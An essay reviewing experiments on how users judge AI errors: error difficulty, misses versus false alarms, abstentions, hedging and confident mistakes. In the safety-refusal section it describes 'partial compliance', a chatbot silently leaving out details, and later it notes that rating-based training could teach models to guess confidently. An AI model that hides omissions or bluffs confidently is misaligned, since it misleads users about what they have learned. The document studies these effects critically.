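| Errors in ten diagrams | Worth of the chance | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less for a tool that made more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. The difficulty of the failed tasks mattered even less, with bids only slightly lower after errors on easy diagrams than on hard ones (p = 0.16).

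This result is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, nearly as much as the whole effect of going from one error to five. Their estimate is compatible with a penalty of up to about 3 cents for easy-task errors, and the penalty for two extra errors was only 2 or 3 cents. Easy-task errors could therefore be as damaging as two extra errors without the experiment detecting it.

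The design also encouraged participants to focus on the number of errors. Before bidding, they saw a summary that included the percentage of errors, so they had less need to guess the error rate from the kind of mistake. The main comparison also averages bids over easy and hard diagrams, which would hide any participants who, like the user in the earlier Bayesian example, bid less for easy diagrams after seeing the tool fail on them and more for hard ones.

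Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation, which distinguishes alignment (how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what users expect) from clarity (how sure users are about what the tool can do). A calculator can do sums no human could and can't hold a conversation, but people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what to expect. In the experiment, failing on the simplest diagrams was strange but about as easy to notice as failing on the most complex ones. If people mainly want clarity, we would expect them to bid about the same for both tools, and they did.

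One exploratory result suggests that expectations still matter to some people. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that AI fails at odd things.

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows that many people can learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they get enough feedback. Participants chose 60 times whether an AI or a random human should solve a mathematics problem. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. By the end, 55% of participants chose this policy when the AI had a name and a human-like presentation,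 and 73% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box". An earlier and larger sample showed no such improvement, apparently because participants had misjudged which problems humans find hard. The later sample had only 117 people, but its results fit the idea that users handle strange errors better when they don't expect the AI to resemble a person.

### Misses and false alarms

Much of the research on misses and false alarms concerns warning systems in cockpits and control rooms. Suppose two alarms each monitor a machine for 1,000 hours, the machine has a fault in 100 of those hours, and each alarm makes 60 errors.

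| | Alarm that mostly misses faults | Alarm that mostly gives false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 83% | 64% |
| Share of silent hours with a fault | 5.3% | 1.2% |

An operator should respond less readily to an alarm that often sounds falsely, and should watch the machine more closely when an alarm that often misses faults is silent. Researchers in this field call acting on an alarm "compliance" and treating its silence as a sign that all is well "reliance", a narrower use of the word than elsewhere. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested the distinction with people who flew simulated drones while searching the ground for targets. A program that monitored the drone for faults was 60% reliable in two of the groups, but it tended to give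 false alerts in one group and to miss faults in the other. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, and their findings were consistent with separate effects on compliance and reliance.

False alarms may do more damage than this account predicts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms made people less willing both to act on alarms and to trust the system when it was silent, whereas misses affected only their trust in its silence. It is hard to justify trusting the silence less after false alarms, because an alarm that goes off too readily should miss less.

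How easily people notice each kind of error may explain part of the difference. An operator who responds to a false alarm discovers that nothing is wrong, but may never notice a miss. Müller (2025) points out in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that most of the studies in which false alarms did more harm used difficult detection tasks. When Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson used errors that were easy to see, misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust.

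In some products, people prefer false alarms to misses. In 2019, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested an assistant that finds meeting requests in emails. They compared two equally accurate versions, one that tended to miss requests and one that tended to flag emails that contained none. People were more willing to accept the version with more false alarms. Freel, Pias and colleagues cite this work in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025) as evidence that whether people accept false alarms depends heavily on how harmful they think ignoring them would be.

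The harm each error does to the user can explain why the preference changes between settings. Suppose a user needs 2 seconds to dismiss a mistaken suggestion and 20 seconds to enter a missed meeting by hand. With the error counts in the table, the assistant that mostly misses requests wastes 1,020 seconds and the one that mostly gives false alarms wastes 300. In a cockpit, false alarms may be the worse error because each one distracts a busy pilot, while a miss may do little harm if the pilot was about to check the instruments anyway. The Swedish public's strict limit on missed emergencies fits the same explanation.

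If people prefer one kind of error because the other has worse consequences, their preference should reverse when the consequences do. Such a preference therefore does not show that people dislike misses or false alarms in themselves.

### Missing somebody on the tracks

Müller ran three experiments, each with 33 members of the public, on an imaginary AI for driverless trains. An instruction video told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Participants then saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights that Müller had added by hand to show whom the AI had supposedly detected. They rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

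Participants still judged it by danger. The table shows the average ratings in the first experiment for cases where the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see.

| Position of the missed person | Under 40 m away | 40–80 m away | Over 80 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | 36 | 57 | 62 |
| Outside the train's path | 69 | 77 | 82 |

No other factor in the experiment made as much difference. Participants gave an average rating of 54 when the AI missed people in plain view, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 95 when its detection was perfect. Even this moderate effect of obviousness is uncertain. People who are hard to see also tend to be further away, which gives the train more time to brake. And the AI had often detected the people in plain view before it missed them, so participants may have disliked that it lost track of them.

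The participants did not simply add up mistakes. They rated the AI higher when it missed somebody in only two of the ten images, but whether it missed them in three images or in all ten made no significant difference. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone lowered the average rating by 16 points, but in the third, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered it by only 6 points. Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of their ratings for the separate images, so a few bad moments seem to have had a disproportionate effect on the overall rating.

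False alarms received higher ratings than misses, 79 compared with 65, but most of this difference came from cases where the missed person was on or near the tracks. When the missed person or wrongly highlighted object was outside the train's path and more than 40 metres away, the ratings did not differ significantly. This fits the explanation that people judge errors by the harm they do, since a miss far from the tracks does little more harm than a false alarm.

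Müller treats the effect of position as a problem for safety audits, because the participants judged the AI on a task it was not given. An auditor measuring how well a detector finds people should ignore where they are standing. But a passenger deciding whether to board a driverless train cares about collisions, and missing a person on the tracks is much worse than missing one on a distant platform. The participants' standard may therefore be more relevant to public acceptance, although engineers would have to apply it to the whole train and not only to the detector.

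### One serious error at the end

Freel and colleagues tested severity and timing together. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI made exactly one mistake, a false alarm that came first, last or at a random point. A separate group had already judged which false alarms were severe. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

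Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. The group that saw a severe error at the end had the lowest score, 2.72. The group that saw a mild error at the end scored 3.35, so timing alone does not explain the low score. One participant wrote that the AI had "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one", which is close to saying that the kind of error matters more than the number.

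The evidence that severity and timing interact is weaker than the evidence that each matters alone. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, severity and timing each remained barely significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), but their interaction did not remain significant (p = 0.08). A late, severe error significantly reduced trust in the military setting but not in the social media one. However, with 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in the social media setting.

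If an AI never changes, the order of its errors doesn't affect how good it is. Order can matter if the AI might have changed, because its latest results are then the best guide to the next one. But the participants had little reason to think this classifier had deteriorated after 13 correct answers. More probably, they remembered the last image best, or the people who saw an early mistake had time to regain confidence. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging a demonstration to end well.

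People can also lose more trust in an AI over the same mistake when the outcome is bad. In an experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise an image, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then answered again. When the recommendation was wrong, trust fell further if the final result was bad than if it was good. It also fell slightly further if the participant had been right before seeing the recommendation, although this difference was only marginally significant. Participants were judging the aid partly by luck and by their own performance, neither of which is part of its error profile.

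### Opinion and use

The experiments by Freel and colleagues and by Müller measured only opinions. In the diagram experiment, difficulty affected people's questionnaire answers but barely affected their bids. One could conclude that the kind of error changes what people think of an AI but not whether they use it.

Asking people what they will do is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would like to complete tasks with how they actually completed them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it. More than 21% used it to work out what day it will be two days after a Monday. Actual use differed significantly from predicted use on 8 of the 12 easy tasks but only 3 of the 12 difficult ones. Someone who says they would never use a chatbot again after it makes a foolish mistake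 may well be wrong.

But the difference between opinion and use cannot explain all of the results. Parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes were less likely to choose Dewey, and Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's participants disagreed more with an aid that had failed on easy trials. Both are behaviours, although neither involved paying for the system. Operators of warning systems also change what they do in response to misses and false alarms.

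A better explanation is that the kind of error affects use when people learn something new from it, or when some errors have worse consequences for them than others. Participants in the diagram experiment knew the tool's error rate, and they lost the same 50 cents for every failure. Parents who read five conversations with Dewey did not know how often it was right, so they had to judge from the mistakes they saw. A person choosing a medical program or a driverless train may know the error rate but still face errors with very unequal consequences. This explanation fits the existing results reasonably well, but nobody has tested it by varying both what people can learn from the errors and how unequal the consequences are in one experiment.

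### An experiment to separate the explanations

Such an experiment would measure opinion and paid use in the same people. Participants would try a tool on 20 tasks, half easy and half hard, and see it fail on six. One group would see all six failures on easy tasks, another would see all six on hard tasks, and a third would see failures with no obvious pattern. Anthis and colleagues propose a similar experiment, with errors that occur at random or depend on an inconspicuous feature such as an unusual character in a label. They expect use to fall more when the pattern is hidden than when it is strange.

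Participants would then bid separately for help with easy and hard tasks. The researchers would tell a random half of each group exactly how often the tool succeeds at each type of task. These participants could learn nothing more from the kind of error. They should bid less for help with the type of task the tool is bad at, but their total bids should be the same whether it fails on easy tasks or hard ones. If the total was still lower for the tool that fails on easy tasks, people would seem to dislike foolish errors for their own sake. If the total was lower only among participants who did not know the success rates, the company could solve much of the problem by publishing the rates.

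To study costs, the researchers could add a detection task in which a miss costs the participant 50 cents and a false alarm costs 5 cents, and then swap the amounts for a second group. The two groups' preferences would differ if people cared only about cost, and would differ less if people disliked misses themselves, whatever they cost.

The experiment would need more participants than the diagram study had. Based on Anthis and colleagues' estimate of how much bids vary, it would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-cent difference between two groups. It should also last several weeks, because people who are put off by a strange pattern of errors on the first day may have learned to work around it by the twentieth.

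## Whether users prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer

System B gives 11 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones per 100 questions than System A, which answers everything. Most people approve of this trade-off when researchers describe it in general terms. But when people rate responses one at a time, they rate "I don't know" lowest, well below false answers.

### Abstentions and false answers side by side

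The most direct comparison comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 599 American adults a chatbot's responses to 18 questions, such as "What happens if you swallow gum?" Each response was correct, false but believable, or an abstention (the researchers call these refusals) with the words "I'm unable to answer that question". One group saw nine correct answers, nine false ones and no abstentions. Two groups saw two abstentions and two saw four, with the other responses split equally between correct and false. One group in each pair also saw a reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

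The table shows how satisfied participants were with each kind of response, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two abstentions, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four abstentions, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

All four groups liked false answers much better than abstentions. On average, answers, whether correct or false, scored about 1.94 points higher than abstentions, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Giving a reason raised the score of rare abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91, but it did not significantly help when abstentions were frequent. Even a rare abstention with a reason scored more than a point below a false answer.

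Participants noticed some difference in quality, rating the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and of false answers at about 3.1. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many participants must have thought that the false answers were partly right or might be right. They preferred a doubtful answer to no answer, which is different from preferring an answer they knew to be wrong. The result therefore doesn't show whether people count errors or judge them by kind. Somebody who only counted failures would also give abstentions the lowest score, because an abstention was the only failure they could be sure of.

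The experiment put abstentions at a disadvantage in other ways. Participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so an answer that might be right was better than none. They rated how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and an abstention doesn't contain one. The questions also left out obscure topics, and the abstentions were rotated across all of them, so the chatbot sometimes couldn't say whether tap water is safe to drink. Failing on such an easy question makes a chatbot look incompetent. People would probably be more forgiving if it said it didn't know the population of a small village.

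Still, if users scored responses as these participants did, System A would average about 3.6 and System B between 3.3 and 3.4, so a company that judged its products by satisfaction with each response would rate A higher. For B to match A, users would have to rate abstentions at about 3.2, higher than false answers, because B also withholds some correct answers.

### Opinion of the whole system

After the last question, participants rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it again. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. People can therefore dislike each abstention and still rate the chatbot about as highly as one that never abstains, at least after one session of about 17 minutes.

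Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for closure, the personality trait of wanting definite answers and disliking uncertainty. Participants with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above average) rated the chatbot that never abstained 0.41 points above the others. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. An AI that always answers may therefore be most likely to mislead the people who most want one.

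Participants' stated principles were quite different from their ratings. On average, they agreed that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information (4.1 out of 5) and that they feel reassured when an AI admits its limits instead of guessing (3.7). They were neutral on whether they would rather get some answer than none (3.0). A pollster who asked only about ethics would conclude that the public wants System B.

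Participants rated the chatbot's remaining answers as no more accurate when it abstained, whether it did so twice or four times. They were right, because half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The experiment shows that people don't assume an AI abstains on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. They might still learn this about a system like B, which is right in 89% of the answers it gives, if they found out which answers were right.

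Interviews with people who used an AI tool at work suggest that it is common both to value "I don't know" and to be put off by it. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), which describes a tool for research on policy and development, one interviewee said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer" they were looking for. This makes sense for a researcher, since a gap in the evidence can itself be a finding. Another interviewee said that if the tool kept declining to answer, "I'm just going to go and use Google". That person might be no worse off, because a search could turn up the answer, but the tool would have lost a user.

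### Refusals on grounds of safety

Chatbots also refuse requests that they could fulfil but that the company considers harmful. Users have a different complaint about these safety refusals than about an "I don't know". They may feel accused of something, and they know that the chatbot could have helped.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 participants to study reactions to safety refusals. Each participant read a request together with a motive. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or might want to turn the jokes against certain groups. The chatbot then complied fully, refused flatly, refused with reasons, offered related information, or gave "partial compliance", a general answer that left out the usable details without mentioning the omission.

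Participants preferred full compliance even when the motive was harmful, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. Of the alternatives, they responded best to partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

A company should not use partial compliance, a vague response that hides a refusal, when its AI doesn't know the answer. Hiding a refusal this way may do little harm, but hiding ignorance leaves the user thinking they have learned something. It would be more honest to state which part of the question the AI can answer and where the user might find the rest. One person interviewed for *Learning from AVA* described doing this when asked a question they can't answer.

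The distinction also affects how to read the results of Nahar and colleagues. Participants could not tell from "I'm unable to answer that question" whether the chatbot lacked the knowledge or the permission, and those who had met many safety refusals could easily have assumed it lacked permission. The groups that saw a reason are therefore a better test of how people react to ignorance. In those groups, false answers scored 1.1 points higher than abstentions when abstentions were rare and 1.7 points higher when they were frequent. When the chatbot gave no reason, the gap was about 1.8 points at both frequencies.

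### What people do after an AI abstains

Someone annoyed when an AI declines to answer may still take its advice the next time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered judge-advisor experiment. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones.

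The AI gave one group advice on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The instructions had described this as a deliberate policy of giving advice only when useful. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers counted how many participants switched.

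Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53.3% of responses followed the AI's advice if it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, the figure was lower with abstention (68.1%) than without it (73.4%), but this difference was not significant on its own. The two differences almost cancel out across the whole sample, so a company that tested an abstaining adviser on a mixed group of customers could conclude that abstention had no effect, even if it made confident customers more likely to follow advice and others less likely.

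For the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they took the AI's advice after first choosing a bad option. With the AI that always advised, they took its advice in 57% of these cases in the early decisions and 41% later. With the AI that abstained, they took it in 61% of these cases before the first abstention and 67% afterwards.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing an AI's advice against their own judgement, so an occasional break keeps them willing to listen. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI (2.1 out of 5 instead of 2.6), while the other participants reported the same effort with either version. But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

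The experiment was in one respect an unusually harsh test of abstention, because the AI abstained at random, its advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The abstentions therefore deprived participants of good advice without preventing any mistakes. System B's abstentions would be more useful because it withholds mostly wrong answers, although users who get no feedback would not see the benefit. The test was generous in another respect, because the researchers had tried out their instructions on 360 people until readers found the policy clear and credible, whereas few chatbot users have read an explanation of why their chatbot sometimes can't answer.

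An abstention can also affect how people do the task themselves. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. This undid part of the harm that inaccurate predictions had caused, but clinicians also missed more findings and undertreated patients more often than when they worked without AI. Perhaps they took a withheld prediction as a weak sign that the finding was absent. Harm appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

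*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that when an AI deferred to people in a conservation task, telling them it had deferred and showing them its own prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. Developers therefore can't assume that people will perform as well after an abstention as they would have without AI.

### Answers that come with a warning

An AI can hedge instead of abstaining, so that the user still gets an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the internet, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as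 "It's not clear, but it seems…". The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% |

(The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column is not the exact average of the other two.)

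First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and made their answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because participants relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They still relied on it far too much, since participants without the AI did far better on the questions it got wrong. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

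The researchers attached these hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 when the AI was right. If those figures hold elsewhere, a hedge helps on average when the answer has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The 15 answers that System B withholds have a 73% chance of being wrong, well above that threshold, so hedging on them would be worthwhile.

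But first-person hedges, which protected users best, also made people least keen to use the AI. Participants' intention to use it was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed.

Psychologists had found a similar pattern with advisers in general. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or called one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*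 notes, as an exception, that participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

People therefore seem to dislike an adviser who lacks confidence more than they dislike uncertainty about the facts. Someone who says "There is a 70% chance of rain" conveys that rain is uncertain but still sounds more competent than someone who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain." In further experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), adding an interval around a numerical forecast generally made people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, though the effect was not always significant.

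This suggests that AI companies could reduce the drawbacks of hedging by having their systems give ranges or probabilities. But a hedge protects users only if it makes them more careful. If an interval makes an AI more persuasive, it could increase overreliance on wrong answers, especially if the interval is too narrow. Gaertig and Simmons measured how people responded to advice, whereas Kim and colleagues also measured whether people reached the right answer. It would therefore be worth repeating the medical experiment with probabilities in place of "I'm not sure".

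The reason an AI gives for its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI that attributed its uncertainty either to randomness in the data or to gaps in its knowledge. Both explanations reduced reliance compared with an AI that expressed no uncertainty, and both modestly increased satisfaction. Reliance was lowest when the explanation was randomness.

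This is surprising, because randomness should affect everybody's predictions. If nobody can foresee who will have an accident, users have little reason to prefer their own guess to the AI's. They have a better reason to use their own judgement when the AI lacks information, since they may have that information themselves. Participants may have taken "the data are random" to mean "this prediction is worthless". Their satisfaction rose while their reliance fell, so a company that looked only at reliance would miss that users liked the candour.

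### When a wrong answer costs money

Participants in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. If people dislike abstentions only because a wrong guess does them no harm, they should dislike them less, or even prefer them, when mistakes have serious consequences.

The nearest evidence concerns people's own willingness to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about film details and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

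In two of these experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI, and they asked less often when money was at stake. In the one that reminded them of the stakes before every question, the average number of questions on which they asked the AI fell from 5.3 out of six to 4.5. The share of questions that participants with access to the AI declined to answer also rose, from 2% to 8%. That share rose from 1% to 7% in a third experiment, which displayed the AI's advice automatically, but hardly changed in the other experiment where participants could choose.

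Costs made people more cautious, but not nearly cautious enough. With reminders and access to the AI, participants declined 8% of the questions and got about 16% right, losing roughly 6 cents per question. They would have lost nothing if they had declined every question. Participants facing the same stakes without the AI declined 41% of the questions.

When an AI supplies a wrong answer, users lose their own inclination to say "I don't know". These experiments did not include an AI that abstained, but one that did so on the film questions would presumably have preserved much of that inclination. Nobody seems to have tested, with real losses at stake, whether users would appreciate the abstention.

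### Choosing between System A and System B

A test could let people try both systems and then choose one. Participants would answer 20 hard factual questions with a version of System A, which would get 16 right and 4 wrong, and 20 with a version of System B, which would get 15 right, get 2 wrong and abstain on 3. Half would start with each system. They would earn 10 cents for every right answer and nothing for a blank, and the cost of a wrong answer would differ between groups. The table shows what participants would earn from 20 questions if they copied every answer and left a blank whenever the system abstained.

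| Cost of a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| 10 cents | $1.20 | $1.30 |
| 50 cents | −$0.40 | $0.50 |

Everybody would start with a few dollars so nobody could end up in debt. During the trial, a random half of each group would see the right answer after every question, and the rest would get no feedback. After the trial, participants would choose one system for another 20 questions with the same stakes.

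If people dislike abstentions only because wrong answers usually cost them nothing, most people who get feedback should choose A when mistakes are free and B when each costs 50 cents. The evidence from the film questions suggests that they would shift in this direction, though perhaps not completely. If most still chose A when mistakes cost 50 cents, even after seeing it lose them money, they would seem to dislike "I don't know" for its own sake.

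Comparing participants with and without feedback would show how far the preference depends on what users can see, since those without feedback would see B's abstentions but perhaps none of A's mistakes. If they chose A while the participants with feedback chose B, the company would need to show users the errors that abstention prevents, for instance by publishing how often the withheld answers would have been wrong. With about 390 people in each of the six groups, or about 2,300 in total, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if 50% of one and 60% of the other chose B.

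Two additions would make the test more realistic. Some participants could search the web for a minute after an abstention, like the interviewee who threatened to go to Google. Others could use a third system that gives its doubtful answers with a stated probability instead of withholding them. This system might do better than both A and B, because its users would see no warning on the 75% of answers that are right and could decide whether to gamble on the rest.

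Participants should also rate each response as they go, as they did in Nahar and colleagues' study. They might well give B's abstentions the worst ratings and still choose B when their own money is at stake. If so, a company that trained its models on the ratings would teach them to guess when customers would prefer them to abstain.

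## What a confident error does to trust, and how often users notice it

If people judge an AI by the kind of error it makes, a confident error should reduce their trust more than a hedged one, but only if they notice it. Users who haven't noticed the error can judge the answer only by how it looks and sounds, and a confident tone makes a wrong answer more believable, so the error can increase their trust until they discover it.

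### Before the user finds out

People are bad at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that each of 40 answers was right. Each participant read the questions with answers, and usually explanations, from one of three models that are now obsolete: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The 122 participants who saw the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

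Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user has time to recheck 20 of the 100. A user who picked answers at random would catch 4 errors on average. One who rechecked the 20 least convincing answers, and judged them as well as these participants did, would catch 5 or 6, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. If the user could see the model's own probabilities, they would catch 9 or 10.

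Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on multiple-choice questions. The size of the overestimate is hard to interpret, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions would have expected a better score.

The other 179 participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They believed the unsure answers less. They also found long explanations more convincing than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

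Steyvers and colleagues had not matched these phrases to the models' real confidence. To estimate what matching would do, they kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In these, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Doubting an answer doesn't help much if you don't have a better one, though outside a laboratory people could look it up.

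People can think an AI is confident even when it doesn't say so. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In five of them, participants watched a person and an AI make choices and rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. The same rules generated both agents' behaviour, so neither performed better.

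| Task, and how the researchers described the AI | Participants | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, "robot" with human-like behaviour | 113 | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a faint pattern, "robot" with machine-like behaviour | 109 | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a faint pattern, "computer algorithm" | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with more (or fewer) people, "computer algorithm" | 59 | 63 | 59 |
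| Naming the emotion on a face, "computer algorithm" | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Participants attributed more confidence to the AI on the pattern task and, to a lesser extent, on the population questions. There was no overall difference on emotions. Expectations about accuracy probably explain some of this. In another experiment, participants watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. When the two then performed equally well, the one with the better record seemed slightly more confident (59 compared with 55). A good record may therefore make an AI seem more confident than it is when it next makes an error.

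This impression probably also affects what people do. When an adviser disagreed with participants on the pattern task, their odds of changing their answer were about four times as high if they thought the adviser was an algorithm. None of these agents was a chatbot, and a chatbot's wording gives users more cues for judging its confidence. However, participants also took quick responses as a sign of confidence, and chatbots often answer within seconds. If the results extend to chatbots, an AI's plain statement that a medicine is safe will sound more confident than the same words from a person, so more of its errors will come across as confident.

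### After the user finds out

Studies of witnesses can cleanly test whether confidence backfires, because experimenters can give two people the same error and vary only how sure they sound. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) did this with two witnesses to a car accident. According to a British Psychological Society summary, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After participants learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

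This reversal seems to have happened because participants treated the mistake as evidence of how reliable each witness's confidence was. The number of errors can't explain it, since both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, and neither mistake was about the accident. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that credibility depends on whether speakers had good reason to believe what they said. By that standard, users might forgive a chatbot more readily for confidently repeating a respected encyclopedia's mistake than for inventing a reference.

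We seem to learn to judge people by how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports experiments in which both adults and children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to judge an informant, but only the adults thought less of informants whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how long the damage to trust lasts when the adviser is an AI. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. But for one group, it got questions 11 to 15 all wrong while stating 70–100%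 confidence.

After those five errors, the group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw such a run. They were also worse at judging whether the AI was right (78% correct, compared with 89%). The AI had gone back to normal, so their caution cost them money. They earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2, or about 54 cents less over the remaining 45 questions.

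A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 3.7 cents |
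| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 2.9 cents |

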